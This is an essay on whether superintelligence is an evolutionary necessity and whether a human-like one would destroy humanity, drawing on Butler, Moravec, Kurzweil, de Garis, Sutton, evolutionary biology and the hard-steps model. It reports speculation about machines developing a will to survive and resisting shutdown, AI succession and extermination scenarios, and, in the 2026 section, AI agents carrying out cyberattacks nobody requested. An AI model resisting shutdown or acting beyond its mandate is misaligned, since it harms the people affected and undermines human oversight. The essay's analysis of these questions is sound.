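# Is superhuman machine intelligence an evolutionary necessity, and would a human-like one eradicate humanity?

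## The two claims and what their words mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do only one thing. His definition does not specify what the intellect runs on or what goals, if any, it has.

People speculated about superhuman machine intelligence long before there were computers, and two claims about it are often made together. The necessity claim is that machine intelligence above the human level is a natural or unavoidable product of evolution. The eradication claim is that a superintelligence resembling the human mind would destroy humanity. The two claims rest on different grounds, and a reader can accept some of the steps in each and reject others.

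The necessity claim runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution tends to produce greater intelligence over time.
2. Technology continues the evolution of life by other means.
3. Machines can, in principle, exceed human intelligence.
4. People, or the machines themselves, will go on improving machines until this happens, and nothing will stop them.

The argument concludes that superintelligence will come as the next step of evolution. The forecast that it will come depends only on the premises that such machines are possible and that the effort to build them cannot be stopped. The steps about evolution add that its arrival is "natural". Some defenders of inevitability omit those steps. For example, the AI researcher Richard Sutton has a four-step argument that starts from human disagreement rather than biology.

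The eradication claim is conditional:

1. Suppose that a superintelligence exists and that its mind resembles ours.
2. Minds like ours push aside or kill weaker rivals when they gain by it.
3. Humans would be its weaker rivals and could not stop it.
4. It would carry on until nobody was left.

The argument that a human-like superintelligence would end humanity does not depend on whether superintelligence is inevitable. If superintelligence were bound to arrive and then kept people in comfort, the necessity claim would be true and the eradication claim false. If governments banned it forever, but any human-like version would have killed everyone, the necessity claim would be false and the eradication claim true. Even if both claims are true, humanity may not be doomed, because the machine that evolution makes unavoidable might not be human-like.

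### Where the claims come from

The novelist Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, and in late 1862 he anonymously published a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that began with the lever and has developed far faster than plants or animals did. He writes that people are creating their own successors and will one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expects the machines to treat us kindly because they will depend on us, but near the end he demands the destruction of every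 machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He reused the material in his satire *Erewhon* (1872).

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes humanity's machine successors as its children. He points out that much of what humans pass on is now stored in libraries and computers rather than genes, and that machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining it. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argues, culture can continue without human biology. He calls this a genetic takeover and pictures the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In biology, a major evolutionary transition happens when units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger one, or when inherited information starts to be passed on in a new way. Moravec's takeover would be the second kind, since designs would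 be inherited instead of genes.

The idea still circulates. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, the journalist Laura Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where, as one guest paraphrased it, the host congratulated the guests on being the last generation that would need to think about biological procreation, and said they could upload their consciousness instead.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the most explicit evolutionary case. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next, so progress keeps speeding up. On his timeline, the first cells took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion (when most large animal groups appeared) tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and a change on the scale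 of the World Wide Web now takes only a few years. Kurzweil chose these milestones himself, and a list drawn up from the present is likely to over-represent recent events. He accepts the necessity claim, concluding that an intelligence mostly outside biology will be "the next step in evolution". He rejects the extinction claim because he thinks biological humans will survive, no longer as the leading intelligence, among machines that seem to them like servants.

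In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argues that commercial incentives and arms races will push people to give machines increasing autonomy. He also argues that some self-modifying machines will gradually develop a will to survive, and that these will be the hardest to switch off. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, objected that computers are expressions of human power and that people use them, not the other way around.

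Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who used simulated evolution to design neural networks, expects a war between people over whether to build superhuman machines. He calls these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, in *The Artilect War*, a 2005 book that he later condensed into a conference paper. Cosmists want to build them, out of something close to religious feeling. Terrans are opposed because artilects might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and Terrans count them as enemies too. De Garis predicts that the war will take place later this century and kill billions. He expects the Terrans to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards it would be too late, and the Cosmists to anticipate the attack and prepare for it. When he asks lecture audiences whether artilects should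 be built, they divide about evenly, from 60/40 to 40/60.

De Garis describes artilects as trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. To estimate the human brain's processing rate, he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and by 10 bits per second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits per second. He estimates that a hand-held machine that stored one bit on every atom, and switched each in a quadrillionth of a second, would reach 10⁴⁰ bits per second, or 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times the brain's rate. This ratio compares only raw operations. By Bostrom's definition, the machine would be superintelligent only if it also out-thought people in nearly every field, and de Garis grants that its builders would still need principles from neuroscience to make it intelligent.

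### What counts as evolution

These writers rely heavily on the word "evolution" but do not always mean the same thing by it. In biology, it means that populations of living things change over generations, largely through natural selection. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of those traits. When all three hold, the population changes whether or not anyone intends it.

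Natural selection can happen in a mown lawn. Some dandelions flower higher than others, and seedlings take after the parent plant. The mower cuts the tall ones before they seed, so after enough summers most of the dandelions are short. If height depended only on how wet the soil was, and seedlings did not inherit it, mowing would not make the next year's plants shorter. Biologists call the expected number of descendants that a variant leaves its fitness. A short dandelion is fitter in a mown lawn but may be less fit in a meadow, where taller neighbours shade it. Fitness does not measure merit, and Lewontin's conditions do not include intelligence.

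They do not mention genes either, so machines could in principle meet them. Much then depends on who or what does the selecting. Butler had already written in his letter in The Press that usefulness to man has done among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. This is the breeder scenario, in which AI systems evolve but humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, much as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment and selection acts without human control.

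Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, describes machines evolving under two sets of pressures. On Earth, robot-run companies stay in business only if they please human customers and obey laws that human voters make. What he calls Exes, former companies and former humans, live out in the solar system and redesign themselves as they like, with no voters to answer to. There, in his words, "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". Because the same technology evolves under quite different pressures in the two places, we can predict little about what machines will become from knowing only that they evolve.

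Kurzweil uses the word "evolution" for the development of technology as a whole. In remarks archived by the Computer History Museum (2013), he calls it survival of the fittest, "just like biological evolution". His law, however, depends on a feedback loop in which better tools help to make better tools, and Lewontin's conditions do not require one. Dandelions in a mown lawn can evolve to be shorter without getting better at evolving. The loop may be a fair description of computing, but the evidence for that has to come from computing, not from the record of animal evolution. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a short statement of the same idea, Kurzweil writes that evolution created humans and humans created technology. This is true, but the two processes are different. Humans came from selection among variants, while much of technology comes from engineers who know what they are trying to make.

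"Evolution" has its broadest meaning when it covers the history of the universe. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides that history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a final epoch in which "the universe wakes up". *Cosmos and Culture*, a NASA volume, also divides cosmic evolution into astronomical, biological and cultural parts. One passage supposes that extraterrestrials are a natural outcome of cosmic evolution, and raises the possibility that their cultures have developed to the point where machines are already the predominant intelligence in the universe. Stars and galaxies change, but they do not have offspring that inherit their traits and compete to reproduce, so natural selection cannot be what drives the whole sequence toward minds. A timeline of this kind gives the order of events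 but does not explain what causes the next one.

### How strong a word "necessary" is

In its strongest form, the necessity claim means that superintelligence must arrive whatever happens. This is very hard to defend, because a large enough asteroid or a war that permanently destroyed industry would prevent it, and neither is impossible. The claim can also mean that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, or only that it is likely to arrive, in which case the claim should include a probability and a date.

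Writers on the subject tend to announce the strongest version of the necessity claim and then argue for a weaker one. Butler says that no person "of a truly philosophic mind" can question the coming supremacy of the machines, but a few lines later he calls for a war to prevent it. He notices the difficulty and answers that if such a war has become impossible, our servitude has already begun. De Garis has his Cosmists say that artilects are "inevitable, because we will choose to do it", which makes the inevitability depend on human choice. The reasons for that choice are human curiosity, the money in a large robot industry, and the American and Chinese militaries' fear of each other. His Terrans must think that prevention is possible, or they would have no reason to start a war.

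Kurzweil argued similarly in *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1999) that stopping computer technology would mean repealing the basic realities of economic competition, and that people would never turn down the benefits. These may be good reasons to expect that nobody will stop it, but they depend on markets and governments, so a change in either could undo them, which isn't true of facts about biology. The likelihood version of the claim is more common in recent writing. Zweibelson (2026), in the Marine Corps University Press article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI beyond human cognitive ability "should" arrive within the next decade or less, a prediction specific enough to check.

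### What makes a machine human-like

The eradication claim is about a machine that resembles the human mind, and there are several kinds of resemblance. The most literal is a copy made by whole brain emulation, in which software would reproduce the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan. A successful copy would presumably have that person's memories and temperament. The host of Spinney's dinner party had something like this in mind.

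A machine could instead share only the brain's general way of working. Kurzweil expects engineers to reverse-engineer the brain and reuse what they learn, and de Garis expects the same for artilects. Training material can also make a machine resemble us. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and pick up human turns of phrase, and possibly more, although neither their hardware nor their learning procedure is much like the brain's. Finally, a machine might have motives like ours, such as a wish for status or a fear of death, whatever its design.

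Motives are the resemblance that bears most directly on whether a machine would want to harm anyone. The others matter here mainly if they bring human motives with them, and they might not. Butler's machines have something that serves them as intellect serves us, yet they feel no jealousy or avarice. Moravec's later robots reason at the human level, but separate and much simpler "conditioning modules" determine what they like and dislike. He remarks that keeping a human in bondage takes force and indoctrination, but that an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving. He cites the worker castes of social insects as a natural precedent.

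Moravec is more worried about people. A person who swapped body and brain for superior artificial parts would have great power and no built-in laws, and might "trample the planet, deliberately, or accidentally". He proposes that anyone who wants to go that far be required to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth. This thought experiment proves nothing about real machines, but it fits the eradication claim in one respect, because Moravec sees the greatest danger on Earth in machines that used to be human.

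A machine unlike humans could still be dangerous. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If so, a machine with no human feelings could compete with us. This is why researchers talk about alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour serves the people its makers intend it to serve. A system could be well or badly aligned whether or not it resembles a human.

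### How humanity could end

The eradication claim suggests deliberate killing. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on Kurzweil's website, de Garis describes the Terrans' fear that artilects might decide "for whatever reason" that humans are such pests that they should be exterminated. He presents extermination as a risk that people accept when they build artilects, and does not specify a motive.

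People could also die as a side effect, as insects do when builders pour a foundation. Moravec describes a version of this in his talk, where an entity on the space frontier that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten and its matter and energy used by another. He adds that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" before they convert. This fits poorly with the comfortable retirement he promises humanity earlier in the talk.

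Slow displacement does not require killing anyone. In *Mind Children*, machines take over one human function after another until our DNA "will find itself out of a job". Birth rates might fall and the species dwindle, or people might live on in large numbers but no longer influence what happens. Succession means that control over the future passes from humans to machines, whether or not humans survive. Butler's domesticated humans have gone through succession and are, he supposes, better off than before. Moravec's pensioners can vote and robots cannot, so the pensioners keep control, at least for a while. Showing that machines will take control establishes succession, but human extinction needs a further argument.

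## Whether biological evolution tends toward higher intelligence

The necessity claim starts from the premise that biological evolution tends to produce greater intelligence over time. The highest level of intelligence on Earth has certainly risen. For most of its history the planet had no animals, and it now has crows, octopuses and people. But several quite different processes could have produced this rise, and some involve no tendency toward intelligence.

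### What a large brain costs

Greater intelligence makes an animal fitter only in some environments. A cleverer animal outbreeds its neighbours only if the benefits of its intelligence outweigh the drawbacks, and brains need a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. A person has to find that extra food in bad years as well as good ones.

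Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on what human evolution implies for AI, add that greater intelligence can slow an animal's maturation and is less useful where life is short. For example, a mouse with a bigger brain might be able to learn, by the age of six months, where the local owls hunt. If owls catch most mice before they are three months old, the mouse would bear the burden of the bigger brain from birth but rarely live long enough to benefit. Much of natural selection also acts on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites.

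Brains can shrink as well as grow over the course of evolution. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores within the last 100,000 years, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its brain shrank by about half.

### How the maximum can rise by drift

Even if intelligence brought no advantage on average, the highest intelligence found in any species could still rise over time. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument about complexity in general. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so it could become more complex but hardly any simpler.

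Suppose a thousand lineages all start on the bottom stair of a long staircase. In each round, every lineage moves up or down one stair with equal chance, except that a lineage on the bottom stair stays put instead of moving down. After 100 rounds, the highest lineage will typically be a little over 30 stairs up, and after 400 rounds, more than 60. The bottom stair is still the most crowded, and nothing in the rules favours going up.

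Nearly all living things have no brain, which would be hard to explain if evolution were pushing life in general toward intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) alive today, against about 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. Most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each.

Random drift away from a minimum brain size doesn't rule out selection for larger brains in particular lineages. Biologists can test for such selection by studying animals with brains well above the minimum, which could evolve in either direction, and checking whether their descendants evolve larger brains more often than smaller ones. Selection very probably favoured larger brains in our own ancestors, whose brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. The brains of chimpanzees, which share a common ancestor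 with us, did not triple over the same period.

### Contingency and convergence

Gould also argued that the course of evolution depends heavily on accidents. In his view, as summarised in *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022), replaying the tape of life would produce a completely different set of living things, with different minds. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes the opposite view, pointing to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. Camera-like eyes, for example, evolved separately in jellyfish, octopuses and vertebrates. Conway Morris expects that a rerun would again produce something with an intelligence like ours.

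Gould's case is strongest for particular species, and Conway Morris's for general designs such as eyes and wings. Nobody expects a rerun of evolution to produce *Homo sapiens* again, but it might well produce wings. We can look at how often high intelligence has evolved to decide whether it is more like a particular species or a general design.

Crows have one of the best claims to high intelligence. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and they pass on their ways of using them. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that ravens plan ahead and that chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum,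 told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much what a chimpanzee does with 400 grams.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells around as shields. Part of an octopus's nervous system is in its eight arms, and that part can control the arms without the central brain.

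Dolphins are much closer relatives of ours, but Solé and Seoane describe their brains as combining some archaic features with a hugely expanded cortex. They have complex communication and social lives, but no hands. Shulman and Bostrom say that most of the cleverest animals can handle tools, and name whales and dolphins as possible exceptions. This matters for the necessity claim because a highly intelligent species that can't handle tools might never build a computer.

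#### The 2025 studies of bird and mammal brains

Birds and mammals are separate cases of intelligence evolving only if they did not inherit it from their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Biologists have argued about this for decades. Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet on the outside of the brain, and birds have nothing that looks like it.

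In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that a clump of tissue in bird brains, the dorsal ventricular ridge, has wiring much like that of the mammalian neocortex. He concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that the structures had evolved separately.

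Three papers in the journal *Science* addressed the dispute in February 2025. In one, Fernando García-Moreno's team in Spain followed developing neurons in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos by recording which genes each cell was using. The finished circuits looked very similar, as Karten had said, but they developed in different places, at different times and in a different order. According to the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience's *Birds developed complex brains independently from mammals* (2025), the neurons that process sensory information also form using different sets of genes in birds and mammals.

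In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. Their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, are similar in and around the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium.

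In the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell type uses. They found close similarities between birds and mammals, especially in inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved their advanced circuits independently, but partly from components inherited from a common ancestor. Specialists still disagree about whose view the results support. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the results came closer to Karten's ideas.

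The evolution of neural circuits matters more to the premise about intelligence than the evolution of their components. Intelligence at the level of a crow or a chimpanzee evolved at least twice among vertebrates from a modest starting point, and octopuses developed considerable intelligence from a much lower one. This is good evidence for Conway Morris's view up to that level, but no known lineage outside our own has gone on to develop mathematics or engineering.

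### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of human intelligence may be very weak evidence that evolution tends toward higher intelligence. Human-level intelligence might arise on most planets with life, or it might take extraordinary luck and arise on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who wonders how likely it was lives on a planet where it happened. This observer selection effect is like estimating the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners.

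How much evidence survives depends on an unsettled problem about reasoning from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

One answer uses the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The other answer adds the self-indication assumption, under which your existence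 is evidence that many observers exist. You then start out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning your room number brings you to even odds.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This effect would outweigh almost any evidence. Even if the biological evidence favoured the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ view by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this view is false. Shulman and Bostrom admit that many people will object to settling a factual question almost without looking at the facts. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a small probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

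With the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because we had to have intelligent ancestors in order to ask the question. Crows and octopuses are better evidence because we could have asked it even if they had not evolved intelligence.

This evidence also has gaps. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom take to have evolved only once, so the lucky step could have been the evolution of neurons or of some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. A crow's way of thinking might also be hard to develop into higher intelligence, just as a chess program's methods are.

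Humans have wiped out many other species and are the dominant tool users, so the first species to reach human-level intelligence may usually prevent a second from doing so. The absence of a second therefore doesn't prove that the last stage in the evolution of such intelligence was hard.

### The hard-steps model

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the ageing Sun will probably make it too hot for life in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it would be odd if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable, since the chemistry of life and the burning of stars have little to do with each other. If it usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we live on one of the rare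 planets where it happened in time.

On this view, the path to intelligence includes one or more hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. For example, rolling two sixes in a row is a hard step if you have only a dozen throws, but not if you have hundreds.

Suppose each hard step happens at random, with an average wait much longer than the habitable window. The chance that a given step happens within time t is then roughly t divided by its average wait. For n steps, we multiply n of these small fractions together, so the chance of completing the whole series by time t grows as tⁿ. With four steps, doubling the time makes completion sixteen times as likely.

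Among planets that complete all n hard steps before the window closes at time T, the share that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) shows that these planets finish at nT/(n+1) on average, which leaves T/(n+1) before the window closes. On average, one hard step therefore leaves half the window, and two leave a third. When the steps must happen in a fixed order, the average interval between them is also T/(n+1).

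Surprisingly, these formulas do not depend on how difficult each step is. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares the steps to locks that someone has one hour to pick by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take 1, 10 or 100 hours. The rare people who open them all within the hour spend roughly the same time on each hard lock, around 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who spends longer on one runs out of time for the others. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average.

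If Earth's window T is 5.5 billion years and the remaining gap is 1 billion, setting the expected gap T/(n+1) to 1 billion years gives n = 4.5, or four to five hard steps. Four steps would leave an expected gap of 1.1 billion years, and five would leave about 0.9 billion. The answer depends heavily on the gap. Carter originally used the Sun's full lifetime of about 10 billion years, which put us halfway through, and settled on only one or two steps. In recent models, the remaining time ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. With 1.9 billion years left and a window of 6.5 billion, the formula gives about 2.4 steps.

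A single planet also gives only a rough estimate of the average gap. If there are n hard steps and a window of T years, the chance that a successful planet has a gap of at least g years is (1 − g/T)ⁿ. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as we did, and the formula gives the same figure for a 5.5-billion-year window. With fifteen steps and a gap of 1 billion years, it gives about 5 per cent. The timing can therefore rule out hundreds of hard steps but can barely distinguish two from seven. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

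If the model is right, evolution does not tend toward human-level intelligence in any useful sense. If evolution on a planet must complete four hard steps in a fixed order, and each takes on average ten times as long as the planet stays habitable, the chance of completing all four in time is about one in 250,000.

### The reply from Earth's history

Carter's argument depends on the claim that nothing delayed our arrival. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that a lack of oxygen did. Air with enough oxygen for people to live in long-term has existed reliably for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. The paper estimates that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and that open fires need about 88 per cent. Complex cells and animals need less,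 but their ancestors also had to wait for oxygen to build up. If each stage began fairly soon after conditions allowed it, we arrived late because the planet was slow to become suitable.

They also question the usual way of identifying hard steps, which is to look for events that happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they aren't counted as a hard step. Five popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues grant that these are spaced about 0.8 billion years apart on average, roughly as Carter's model predicts, but they argue that an event can look unique without having been unlikely.

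A trait that seems to have evolved only once may also have evolved in other lineages that died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestors of plants took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and it became the part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, though biologists long thought the plant case was unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

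The first organisms to evolve an ability can also prevent others from evolving it. The first photosynthetic bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted every rival that was starting to do the same. Modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, removing the closest thing to a second intelligent species. Mills and colleagues add that most of the abilities behind human technology, including tool use and learning from others, exist to some degree in other animals.

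Carter had already considered the oxygen objection in his 2007 paper. He suggested that the rise in oxygen resulted from one of the hard steps, the evolution of sexual reproduction, which led to more varied life and so to the burial of more carbon. If he is right, the wait for oxygen was part of the wait for an improbable step. Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis had evolved, rising oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if the rise was unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model with geological steps would survive, and they do not claim to have falsified Carter's model. But they show that our late arrival has another reasonable explanation, so the timing alone can't establish that we were improbable.

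Telescopes may eventually help settle this. If there are no hard steps, many old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich air, and some should show signs of technology. Astronomers have found no such signs, but they have searched only a tiny part of the sky in depth. Even in this more hopeful account, Mills and colleagues do not say that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

### What a biological trend could tell us about machines

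Evolution shows that ordinary matter can be intelligent. In the 1970s, Moravec used this to argue that intelligent machines were within reach. He compared them to aircraft, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom set out the steps such an argument needs: evolution produced human intelligence, so this was not very hard for evolution to do; it is therefore not extremely hard for engineers, who will probably succeed before long.

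The observer selection effect weakens the claim that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom think the claim still has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption alone. The further claim that engineers could also produce intelligence without great difficulty needs evidence from engineering.

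They also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. Simulating about 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. They noted that engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing the chemistry of cells, but could not say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Developers have since built language models without repeating evolution.

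A trend in animal brains would tell us much less about machine intelligence, because such trends occur in lineages where parents pass on traits to offspring, and machines do not descend from us by reproduction. Fossil horses generally became larger over some fifty million years, but that trend does not help predict the size of cars. Engineers can build a larger computer without waiting for selection to favour it, and they can supply the energy it needs, whereas an animal has to forage enough food to sustain a larger brain, even in a hard winter.

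The lack of a trend would not count against superintelligence either. Even if Carter is right that almost no planet with life produces anyone who could build a machine, people already exist on this one, and those odds do not apply to what they build next. Machines might later begin to evolve by meeting Lewontin's conditions themselves, but that would depend on how people build and copy them, and the fossil record contains no evidence about it.

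## The argument that people will inevitably build superintelligence

Animal evolution cannot tell us whether machines will surpass people, so the case for inevitability has to rest on what people will do. Richard Sutton rests his case there. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he gave a four-step argument:

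1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Because this includes augmented humans, it is easier to defend than the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is an evolutionary necessity. If people enhanced their minds with implants and these enhanced people came to run everything, his prediction would come true even if no machine on its own had ever surpassed human intelligence.

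The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) describes a speech Sutton gave the same month, in which he laid out the same four steps and called AI the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe. None of the four steps depends on that description or includes a date. Sutton is certain about the long run but quite uncertain about the next fifteen years. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he had earlier put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

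### Restraint without a world government

Sutton is right that no single authority speaks for humanity, but states have restrained dangerous technologies without one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons, and almost every country has joined it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

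Other attempts failed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for most of the next two decades. At the Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but in the First World War their successors bombed cities from the air.

States gave up ozone-destroying chemicals fairly easily because industry could make substitutes. Many generals doubted that germ weapons were much use. Nuclear weapons are very useful for deterring enemies, but they require enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can look for. AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of chips that only a few companies can manufacture. But unlike a bomb, a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and better methods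 keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

A ban would also have to last. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each decade that somebody breaks it and builds a superintelligence. The chance that this has happened exceeds 50 per cent after seven decades and reaches 88 per cent after twenty. If the risk instead halves every decade, because inspectors get better and the ban becomes customary, the chance that anybody ever breaks it is about 19 per cent. In saying "over time", Sutton therefore assumes that restraint will not grow stronger as the technology gets cheaper.

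### The attempt to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops some of the most advanced AI models. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

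Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that three other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expressed support for the proposal, and that Altman promised to let in evaluators too. But President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Despite his support, Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new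 capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps to the whole industry, but the companies' commitments were voluntary. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk, as the Greek site InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

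He asked for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Its "speed limit" would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.

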